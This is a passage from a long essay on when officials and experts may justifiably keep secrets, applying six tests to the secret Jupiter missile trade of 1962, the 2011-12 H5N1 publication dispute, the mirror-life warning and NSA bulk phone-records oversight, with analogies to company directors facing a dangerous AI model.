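Events in 1963 also suggest that Kennedy's advisers exaggerated the danger. American officials told Turkey and Italy that they were replacing an obsolete weapon with modern missiles on submarines. Turkey's generals hesitated until the United States promised more military aid, according to the National Security Archive (2023), and the last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April. *Pot Pie Withdrawal* finds no serious rift between the two countries, and only a mild reaction from the American public. However, Turkey had received months of negotiation, compensation and an explanation that spared its pride, none of which Kennedy could have offered in a single weekend.

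Secrecy was useful mainly because of the deadline. An open offer would have started an argument among the allies while Soviet crews kept working on the missiles, and Kennedy worried that even three more days of talk would help the crews. Locke's argument from emergency fits this weekend better than it fits any of the earlier cases.

It is less certain that the secret promise persuaded Khrushchev. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein think it gave him a positive reason to withdraw and made retreat less painful. A Digital Archive commentary on the minutes of the Soviet leaders' meeting on 28 October suggests that he probably believed Kennedy's patience had run out. Some historians think he had decided to withdraw before he heard about the offer. If so, the trade did less to prevent a war than its admirers suppose. But Kennedy could not have known this on Saturday night,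 and offering to give up some obsolete missiles was a small concession to make for better odds of peace.

### Twenty-six years of denial

The deception started within hours of Khrushchev's announcement. Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents and told them he had rejected the trade. Dwight Eisenhower, who had negotiated with Khrushchev, asked whether the Soviets had attached any other conditions. Kennedy said the only one was the promise not to invade Cuba.

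Kennedy then helped to discredit Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, who had first proposed the trade. In December a *Saturday Evening Post* article by two of Kennedy's friends quoted an unnamed official as saying that Stevenson had "wanted a Munich", meaning a surrender like the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) reports the historian Gregg Herken's finding that the official was Kennedy, who had pencilled the line into a draft. The marked page no longer exists, but one of the two friends described its destruction in a letter to his editor and told his son that the handwriting was Kennedy's.

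McNamara and Rusk assured Congress that there had been no deal. McNamara also put a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, in charge of removing the Jupiter missiles and told him not to ask why. McNaughton later said in an interview for the Kennedy Library that the removal had nothing to do with the crisis. He presumably believed this, and his statement would have misled any historian who trusted it.

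Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, disclosed that he and Dobrynin had discussed the Jupiters, but said the president had already ordered their removal. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern says that the president had never given such an order, and that one of the Turkish sites was due to pass to Turkish control in the month of the crisis. Twenty years after the crisis, several surviving advisers admitted in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that there had been a private "assurance", but still denied that it was a "deal".

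Bundy finally described the Oval Office meeting in his 1988 book, *Danger and Survival*. He wrote that the nine had "denied in every forum that there was any deal", and that in the narrowest sense their denials were usually true. At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* had understated the agreement. Sorensen then confessed that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" about the trade, and that he had cut those passages when he edited the book.

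The reasons for secrecy had changed long before this. On 27 October, secrecy prevented a quarrel in NATO at the height of the crisis. Three days later, when the missiles were already due to leave Cuba, Robert Kennedy refused to put anything in writing, partly to protect his career. Once the Jupiters had gone in April 1963, disclosure could no longer undo the settlement. It might still have damaged Turkey's trust in the United States and made the Soviet government less willing to rely on private American promises. These were decent reasons to wait a few more years. But in 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had been Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told the Turkish parliament that his government had learned of a deal in 1963. After that, the denials seem to have protected only the people making them and the late President Kennedy's reputation.

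### Learning from a false history

About two weeks after the crisis, the Pentagon finished a study of its lessons. The officials who wrote it did not know about the trade, so they concluded that the Soviet Union had withdrawn because it faced "serious military action". This may have been partly right, but they could not ask whether the threat would have worked without the trade.

Bundy acknowledged in *Danger and Survival* that the secret had misled colleagues, allies, the public and later officials into thinking that standing firm had been enough. Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in a passage in RealClearHistory's *JFK Didn't Give an Inch. Or Did He?* (2021) that this belief made later presidents afraid to compromise, because it held them to a standard of toughness that Kennedy had never met. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War history,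 calls the crisis probably the most misused analogy in American foreign policy, and traces its influence from the gradual escalation in Vietnam to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. It adds that hardliners in North Vietnam concluded from the crisis that the Soviet Union was weak, and decided to fight harder in the South.

The most serious charge against the secrecy is that it contributed to the Vietnam War, but it can explain only part of what happened. Bundy, McNamara and Rusk all knew about the trade, and all three later urged President Johnson to escalate the war. The military historian Eliot Cohen, as summarised by USIP, blames the overconfidence that the crisis produced among the presidents' closest aides, several of whom knew exactly how it had ended. Ignorance of the trade matters more for people outside that circle. Johnson was not in the Oval Office on the evening when Kennedy and a few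 advisers agreed on the secret offer, and members of Congress who had to vote on the war could not cite Cuba as evidence that a concession might work.

A company could create the same problem. Suppose the seven directors secretly agree with their competitor that both will shelve their dangerous models, and then announce that the competitor backed down under pressure. The agreement might prevent a catastrophe, but the next board to face such a danger would believe that pressure alone had worked and try it again.

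### The six tests

In the last weekend of October, keeping the trade secret met the test of necessity better than anything in the earlier cases. Kennedy could explain how openness would have added to the danger, which was a few days away at most. The Cordier plan shows that secrecy was not the only option, but nobody could be sure that a public trade would work. Most of the need for secrecy had gone by May 1963.

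**Authorisation.** Americans elect presidents knowing that they negotiate in private, so Kennedy had some authority to make a confidential offer. He had less authority over the missiles themselves, which were in Turkey under a NATO decision and an agreement with the Turkish government. Turkey later consented to their removal, but only after American officials had misled it about the reason. The president's power to conduct diplomacy did not allow his cabinet members to mislead Congress.

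No outsider could have stopped the offer before Robert Kennedy made it. Turkey's generals could have blocked the missiles' removal in 1963 and so kept Kennedy from fulfilling his promise, though they didn't know he had made one. The Soviet leaders were the only outsiders who knew everything.

Kennedy handled dissent far better than Attlee had. He listened to objections all day, then invited Bundy, Ball and Thompson into the small meeting, although all three had argued against the trade. Historians disagree about McNamara. Stern counts him as a strong opponent, while Burr and Nuti count him as a supporter of removing the Jupiters. The objections don't seem to have changed Kennedy's aim, but they probably helped produce a version of the trade that addressed the worry about NATO. However, his later treatment of Stevenson gave others a reason not to offer a president unwelcome advice.

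The tapes are an extraordinary record, but Kennedy recorded his advisers without telling them, and the public did not learn of the tapes until 1973. They don't seem to cover the Oval Office meeting, which the participants remembered differently. Bundy counted nine people there, Sorensen six and Rusk five. The written record is worse, since Robert Kennedy returned Khrushchev's letter and Sorensen altered the diary. Nobody set a date for disclosing the trade, and sixty years later the American government was still withholding dozens of documents about the Jupiters.

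The trade was easy to reverse, because Kennedy or a successor could have kept the Jupiters in place or sent them back. Voters could also remove the officials who had made it, but had to judge them on a false account. Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin that disclosure of the trade could ruin his career. Voters still did not know about it when they elected him to the Senate in 1964, or when he ran for president in 1968, a campaign that ended with his assassination.

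## The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

In December 2011 a board of American experts advised two scientific journals to leave crucial details out of two papers on bird flu. Attlee and Kennedy had hidden their decisions, but the government announced this advice, and the board published its reasons six weeks later. The main secret was how to repeat the experiments. The board's task was more like that of the seven directors than anything in the earlier cases, because its members had confidential access to a dangerous discovery and had to judge how much of it should be made public.

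The H5N1 virus mostly infects birds. People seldom catch it and hardly ever pass it on, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. Before 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily between mammals. Two teams found that it could, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Each team made a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu in some of the same ways as people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

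Both papers gave health officials a reason to prepare for a pandemic and some idea of which changes to look for in wild viruses, but they might also have helped someone start a pandemic.

### A board that could only advise

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the American government on biological research that someone could misuse. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), the department's secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and chooses the chair. The members are outside experts in fields from virology to law enforcement, and all have security clearances, so they can read unpublished papers and hear classified briefings. Scientists and journals don't have to follow the board's advice.

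The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, manages the board, and an NIH employee approves the agenda of every meeting. NIH had also funded both bird flu studies, so it had a stake in the research whose review it was organising.

The board at first unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and passed on the advice on 20 December, in a statement reproduced in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work.

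The board's members explained their recommendation in *Science* on 31 January. They called it unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their situation to that of the physicists of the 1940s. They also wrote that society should not leave such choices to "small segments of government, the scientific community, or society", though the 22 of them had just made one.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and the journals' editors. They read the full and censored papers under tight security. Most favoured publishing the papers in full, once health authorities had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for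 infectious diseases, did not support full publication.

The NSABB met again in a closed session on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's methods and data after some scientific clarifications. The government accepted this advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

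### What changed the board's mind

After reading the revised papers and questioning the scientists, most members decided that the viruses were less dangerous than they had thought. In January they had written that one modified virus spread efficiently and was still highly virulent. They now concluded that neither paper described a virus that was both highly virulent and able to spread between ferrets through the air. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) adds that the board would have had to reconsider publication if the papers had described such a virus.

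The benefits also looked larger after the members saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, which suggested that knowing the mutations could help officials spot dangerous strains. Kawaoka believed that a better understanding of the work's public health implications had influenced the decision. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he said his team had been able to explain how few changes the viruses already circulating would need.

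The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the facts as well as the policy. They thought Fouchier's virus appeared as virulent as the natural strain, and that his paper could help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also doubted that health officials could use the data soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. They added that wild viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract people from the mutations that mattered.

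The unanimous vote in December was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. The members had all relied on the same two manuscripts, and most of them later decided that the manuscripts had given them the wrong impression. Withholding the details at least gave them time to find this out.

### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota and one of the six dissenters, thought the March meeting had been one-sided. In a letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, he wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The letter leaked two weeks after the vote. CIDRAP News, which his own research centre publishes, reported his complaints in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012).

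Osterholm said that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the decision would affect their own work. Nobody who tracked H5N1 on the front line had told the board whether the data would help. He called the classified security briefing "useless", partly because it left out the risk of careless or rogue scientists copying the work. He thought officials were mainly looking for a way out of an embarrassing dispute, and he did not accuse anyone of a sinister motive.

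Patterson replied that there was "no 'right answer'" towards which officials had tried to steer the board (CityNews, 2012). According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments on it from Osterholm. Osterholm said he had tried to get other experts invited, but she wrote that he had not suggested any to her office. Many other members had told her that the security briefing was thorough.

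Patterson's reply is fairly convincing on the details, and Osterholm had just lost a vote. But she doesn't resolve the underlying problem that NIH had paid for the research and also chose who would speak about it. Officials in that position can bias a meeting without meaning to, as can company managers who prepare the papers for a board meeting about their own product. A simple remedy would be to let the members most opposed to a proposal choose some of the speakers.

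Outsiders still can't tell who was right about the briefing, because it was classified. They know about the quarrel only because someone leaked the letter. The letter was mostly about procedure, but it also mentioned an unpublished result of Fouchier's that Osterholm expected to bring the same dispute back to the board.

### Why limited sharing failed

In December the government had also promised to find a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as scientists who track flu outbreaks. In principle this could provide most of the benefit of publication with less of the risk, but nobody managed to make it work.

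Participants at the Geneva meeting noted that no one had agreed who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, or how to send the material securely to laboratories in many countries with different laws. They agreed unanimously that no system for controlling access could be ready quickly, and officials in Washington came to doubt that one was possible. Confidentiality might not have achieved much anyway, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could have worked out what the censored papers left out.

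The number of recipients was a problem in itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who receives the details has an independent 1% chance of leaking them. With 22 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.20, or 20%.

With 300 recipients it is 95%.

However, the 22 people in Geneva did read the full papers, in a guarded room, and gave an informed opinion. Showing a secret to a few people so that they can judge it is much easier than distributing it to everyone who could use it. The seven directors could probably show their evidence to a regulator in the same way. It would be far harder to secretly give hospitals around the world the information they would need to prepare for an attack.

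In March the NSABB urged the government to build a sharing system before the next dangerous paper arrived. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, had asked for the same thing in February. Such a system needs international agreements on access and liability, which take longer to negotiate than the few weeks before a journal's deadline.

### Who spoke for other countries?

All 22 board members who signed the January article worked in the United States. But H5N1 was circulating in Asia, one of the laboratories was Dutch, and a pandemic could have killed people everywhere.

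WHO had a particular reason to worry about American secrecy. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, its member states had adopted an agreement on sharing flu viruses. Countries with outbreaks would supply samples, and recipients would share the benefits. Both teams had obtained their viruses through WHO's earlier sharing network. If the United States now withheld the results from the countries that had supplied the viruses, those countries might stop sending samples.

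In March 2012, the NSABB's majority feared that other governments would see the United States as hiding useful health information and would cooperate less. The concern was sensible, but it left Americans to work out what other countries wanted.

The Geneva meeting did better, because representatives of countries with H5N1 outbreaks attended. But WHO chose the participants and told them not to debate the wider social questions. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, pointed out to CIDRAP News that scientists dominated the meeting and that WHO wanted to protect its fragile agreement. He called the question of how much safety is enough "a values question for society", which is close to Dahl's objection to rule by experts. People in the affected countries may not have agreed among themselves either. They had the most to gain from better surveillance, but many would have had little access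 to vaccines if someone had misused the research.

### The warning about mirror life

The viruses already existed when the NSABB saw the bird flu papers. The board said in March 2012 that officials should look for such dangers early in a research project, not when a paper is ready to publish. Scientists worried about "mirror life" started at a much earlier stage of the research.

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warn in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that it could probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and most of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections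 in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years for when it might become possible.

A few people had raised concerns before. A 1992 letter in *Science* warned that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, Smith (2025) recalls in *Opening remarks*. But in February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate, the journalist Stephen Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Ornes also reports that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt that year to study biological dangers, including mirror life.

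By 2024 an international working group was studying the question, at first in private. One manuscript of its article, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, still has the heading "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation". That December, 38 scientists, including David Relman, who had been on the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, published the article in *Science* with a long technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, but they wanted no new limits on most research into mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. They also asked critics for contrary evidence and called for a debate that included governments and the public.

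This order of events had considerable advantages. Most of the 38 had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to make mirror organisms themselves. People can change their minds about such an ambition more easily in private, and a false alarm does less harm if nobody has announced it. The group went public because ordinary scientific progress would keep making mirror life easier to build, so society needed to start discussing it while it was still very hard. Publishing might have given someone the idea, but it could not have supplied a working method, because none existed. In 2011, the NSABB was dealing with bird flu experiments that had already worked.

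Some scientists did object. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubted both the danger and the need for such an early alarm, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) called for a more nuanced public conversation about the technologies that might lead to mirror life. Two of the five people who wrote it, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the warning. The National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an organisation that grew out of concern about the risk. Some speakers there thought it was too early to choose safety measures, and others thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism that could reproduce.

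Publication has changed scientists' behaviour more than it has changed the law. Nautilus reports that some researchers who had considered making mirror organisms have stopped, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to agree on limits, but ECOticias notes that there is still no widely accepted way to enforce them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, with members from China, South Africa, the United States and Europe, is developing recommendations. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges American policymakers to begin work on laws and treaties now because these take so long.

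### The six tests

In December 2011, the NSABB had a good argument that some secrecy was necessary. It believed the papers would help others make a dangerous virus, and it asked the journals to withhold only the details that would help them. It was willing to reveal that such a virus was possible, although even that might have encouraged a capable laboratory to try making one. The argument was weaker than it first seemed, since the methods were familiar, and by the end of March most of the board no longer accepted it.

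The board was better authorised than the decision-makers in any of the earlier cases. Its powers came from American law and a public charter, and *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board followed established procedures for identifying dangerous research. This is close to what Thompson asked for, since citizens could debate the rules without seeing the papers. But people in other countries had not agreed to those rules. The mirror life group had appointed itself, but this mattered less because it soon disclosed its secret and claimed no power over anyone.

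Outsiders did check the scientists' work, but late. The NSABB examined it before publication, and participants at the Geneva meeting then reviewed the NSABB's advice with full access to the papers. Neither group had the power to stop the research or its publication. The journals delayed publication voluntarily, and the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work.

The board passes the test of dissent more clearly than Attlee or even Kennedy. Six members voted against the majority on Fouchier's paper, and the official findings included both sides' reasons. Osterholm's complaint shows that objectors also need some influence over the evidence presented at a meeting.

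The record is also good. The public learned the votes and the reasons within weeks, and the secret details came out within about six months. The charter expires after two years unless the government renews it. However, the classified briefing, the part of the record that would help most in judging Osterholm's complaint, had no release date.

Board members were easy to replace, since they served limited terms and the Secretary chose their successors. The board could also easily reverse its decision to withhold the details, as it did in March. But publication was permanent, so if the six dissenters were right about Fouchier's virus, replacing the other twelve members would not have helped.

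## American surveillance and the overseers cleared to see it

The experts who read the bird flu papers could advise the journals but not stop them from publishing. American intelligence agencies have worked for almost fifty years under outsiders who are cleared to see their secrets, some of whom can refuse permission. The danger in this case was terrorism, which killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 but did not threaten to end humanity. The case is included for its long record of what happens when a few overseers see secrets on everyone else's behalf. The seven directors might one day have to show their evidence to similar overseers.

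The hardest test for these overseers was the bulk collection of records of Americans' phone calls by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The collection began in late 2001, and by 2013 the records covered most Americans.

### Who was allowed to look

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after presidents had authorised wiretaps for decades without a judge's approval. The Chief Justice picks its eleven members from ordinary federal judges. The court works in secret, and for most of its history it has heard almost only from government lawyers.

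The Senate and the House each have an intelligence committee, whose members receive classified briefings. The "Gang of Eight" consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on both committees. When the president thinks a covert action is exceptionally sensitive, the law lets him tell only these eight.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

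| Body | What it sees | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | Government applications, and testimony from officials | Refuse, or set conditions | Usually hears one side |
| Intelligence committees | Most secret programmes | Question officials, limit budgets, propose laws | Members can't tell the public what they learn |
| Gang of Eight | Operations hidden from the full committees | Object in private | Members often can't consult their staff |
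| PCLOB | Classified papers on counterterrorism | Publish findings and advice | Can't stop anything |

In July 2003, officials briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, on the secret surveillance programme that included the phone records, but the briefing did little to help him oversee it. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms, and the programme continued.

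### A public law with a secret meaning

At first the phone programme ran without court approval, under orders that the president renewed every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the surveillance court approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant, because nobody could know in advance which ones would lead to a terrorist. The court accepted this and renewed its order about every 90 days.

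The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable grounds for linking it to terrorism. The analysts could then see that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach

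100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 numbers.

A secret interpretation of Section 215, a public law, permitted the government to collect nearly everyone's records. In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) argues that most people don't mind if a judge keeps one search warrant secret, but would not tolerate secret rules about when the police may search. He suggests judging a secret law by its effect on people outside the government, its novelty, how much detail the government discloses, and the duration and depth of the secrecy.

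The interpretation of Section 215 does badly on the first four. It affected almost everyone with a phone, it was new, the government disclosed nothing about it, and the secrecy had no end date. The depth of the secrecy is harder to judge. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a huge database of calls, so attentive readers could suspect that the programme existed. They could not know that a court had approved it, or under which law.

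Thompson and Mokrosinska defend secrets that officials keep within limits the public can know, but here the limits were secret. Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 while the programme was running. The Justice Department had prepared a classified paper about the programme for all members. Before the 2011 vote, the House committee offered briefings but did not pass the paper on to the rest of the House.

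Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee, knew about the surveillance and objected to it. He warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not say what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false but could not publicly explain why.

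### The leak and the board's report

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* revealed the programme, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Thirteen senators asked PCLOB to investigate. The board had barely started work, because it had no members between January 2008 and August 2012, and its chairman had taken office a week before the leak.

The board saw classified court opinions and internal investigations, and watched the NSA demonstrate its system. It also held public meetings with critics, former judges and technical experts. In January 2014 it voted 3 to 2 that the programme lacked a legal basis and should end. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) gives four legal objections. The records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and calling all of them "relevant" made the word meaningless. The court had also ordered phone companies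 to hand over future records every day, though the law was about records they already had. The law also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records.

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, had credited the agency's surveillance with helping to disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. By October he had conceded that the phone records had been important in perhaps one or two of them.

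The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the board should have left the legal question to the courts. They also objected to measuring the programme by the plots it had stopped, because investigators could use the records to check quickly whether a foreign plotter had accomplices in the United States, and a negative answer saved time. The majority accepted that this had some value, but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's records. Secret evidence can't settle that disagreement, because it is about values, and the public could join it only after the leak.

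PCLOB found no sign that officials had acted in bad faith or deliberately misused the records on any significant scale. It was more worried about what a later government might do with the records, and about people who would stop calling a journalist or a campaign group if the state kept a list of their calls.

A year later, the board still had to mark its advice to end the programme "Not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015). In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section was due to expire at the end of that month, so Congress could not put off a decision. In June it passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection. Overseers had known about the programme for years, but Congress ended it only under pressure from a leak, a lawsuit and a deadline. Under the Act, phone companies would keep the records, and the government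 would have to request those connected to a particular person, number or similar search term.

### Why the approval figures mislead

From 1979 to 2012 the surveillance court rejected 11 of about 33,900 government applications for wiretaps and searches, or 0.03%. Critics call it a rubber stamp, but ordinary judges reject criminal wiretap requests about as rarely, and the figures count only final applications. The court's lawyers review applications and point out problems to the government, so officials can revise or withdraw them before a judge rules. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told senators that between July and September 2013 the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of cases. His count began just after the leak, when the judges had more reason than usual to look strict.

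The figures can also make the court look more careful than it was. In 2012 the government made 212 applications for business records, a separate category that included the phone programme, and the court rejected none. Most concerned particular investigations, but about four were renewals that covered most of the country's phone calls. Each renewal counts the same in the figures as an order for a single suspect's hotel bill. The court could have refused half of the small requests and still protected hardly anyone's privacy if it approved those four.

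A judge who reasons correctly can also make the wrong decision if the evidence is wrong. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking new phone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of them, about one in nine, had met the required standard of suspicion. Walton concluded that this safeguard had never worked properly, and for several months the NSA needed the court's permission for almost every search. This was a real penalty, but the violations had gone on for more than two and a half years, and the court learned of them only because the government reported them.

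### Reasons that only insiders read

In its early approvals of the phone programme, the court set detailed rules but issued no opinion explaining why the programme was legal. The government had relied heavily in its application on a 2004 ruling about internet records under a different provision. The court did not explain its reasoning on phone records until August 2013, nearly three months after the leak, in an opinion by Judge Claire Eagan.

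An explanation might have helped even if nobody outside could read it. Ashley Deeks argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that officials make better decisions when they must justify them in writing. An official who can't explain why a decision is legal learns that it may not be. The written reasons also limit what she can do later, since colleagues will notice if she departs from them. She may be writing for the officials who will carry out the decision, for a future administration or for foreign allies. She may also consider what the public would think if the document leaked.

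Deeks thinks public reasons are almost always better than secret ones, and argues only that secret reasons are better than none. The phone programme gives this modest claim some support. A judge who had to explain in 2006 why a law about the FBI allowed the NSA to collect records might have noticed that this was hard to justify. But Eagan wrote out her reasons in 2013 and still approved the programme. By then her colleagues had been approving it for seven years, and she had again heard only the government's side.

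### Do overseers drift towards the people they oversee?

Suppose a regulator sends two inspectors to the seven directors every month. Everything the inspectors learn about the dangerous model comes from the company's staff, whom they get to know and perhaps like. When they object, the staff come back with more data, and no outsider is allowed to help the inspectors question it. Nobody will praise them for an objection the public can't hear about. Once they approve something, they share the blame if it goes wrong, which gives them a reason to defend it. The inspectors could come to largely share the company's view without anyone bribing or threatening them.

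There is some evidence that this happened in the surveillance case. By mid-2013, 14 judges had approved the phone programme on 34 occasions. They had all heard only the government's side, much as the five directors share one briefing, and they could rely on one another's earlier approvals. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent experts would be. Former judges of the court told PCLOB that they were comfortable hearing only from the government about individual suspects, but that opposing views would have greatly helped them judge new programmes.

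Still, overseers don't always drift toward the agency's side. Walton restricted the NSA in 2009, and Wyden stayed hostile to the programme through years of secret briefings. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, looked captured when she defended the phone programme after the leak, but within a year she had accused the CIA of secretly searching her committee's computers. Overseers may also side with an agency because its evidence is good, or because party leaders chose members who already agreed with it. An outsider who can't see the evidence has trouble telling these explanations apart.

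PCLOB also had access to secrets, but it decided against the programme. Unlike the court, it invited critics to argue with officials and published its conclusions under its members' names. But the board reported after the leak, when criticism was much easier, and nobody knows what the same five people would have said in 2010.

The 2015 law adopted part of this approach. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must normally appoint an outside lawyer with a security clearance, who can argue against the government. This seems the most useful reform for similar oversight of AI, including by a company's own safety committee, because it adds an opponent while keeping the information secret.

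### A board with one member

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the White House asked PCLOB's three Democratic members to resign within two days. They refused, and he dismissed them the following Monday. The White House did not ask the only Republican, Beth Williams, to leave, and the fifth seat was already empty. The board needs three members to start an inquiry or finalise its recommendations, The Record reported. It had also lost its quorum in 2017, after several members left, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). A president may therefore be able to disable the board just by leaving its seats empty.

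Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Walton, the former head of the surveillance court, ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were illegal and ordered the government to reinstate both men. He wrote that if the president could remove members at will, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The government argued on appeal that Congress had never clearly protected the members from removal, according to MLex's *DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections* (2025).

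In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended Walton's order. It later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a similar dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for the president. *The End of the Independent Agency*, by the law firm Sidley, explains that Congress may no longer protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal without cause. PCLOB's members can argue that a board which only investigates and advises has no such power. In November 2026 James (2026) was still urging the appeals court to side with them in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. The case has now continued past January 2026, the latest Felten could have stayed on the board.

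Williams remains the only member. In April 2026 the board published a staff report supporting Section 702, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Wyden dismissed the report as the work of a former Trump appointee. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) also quotes the board's reply that such reports are allowed under rules it adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. The report's conclusion may well be right, since the full board also found Section 702 valuable in 2014. But readers now have to trust one member, whereas in 2014 they could see that members from both parties had examined the evidence.

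### The six tests

The government had good reason to hide which numbers it was searching, because a suspect who knew would change phones. Hiding the whole programme might have helped to catch careless terrorists, but PCLOB's findings suggest that little was lost when it became public. The government hardly needed to hide its legal interpretation. The board thought the government should have told the public, when Congress renewed Section 215, that it meant to collect records in bulk. In 2015 Congress set out the rules for the programme's replacement in a public law.

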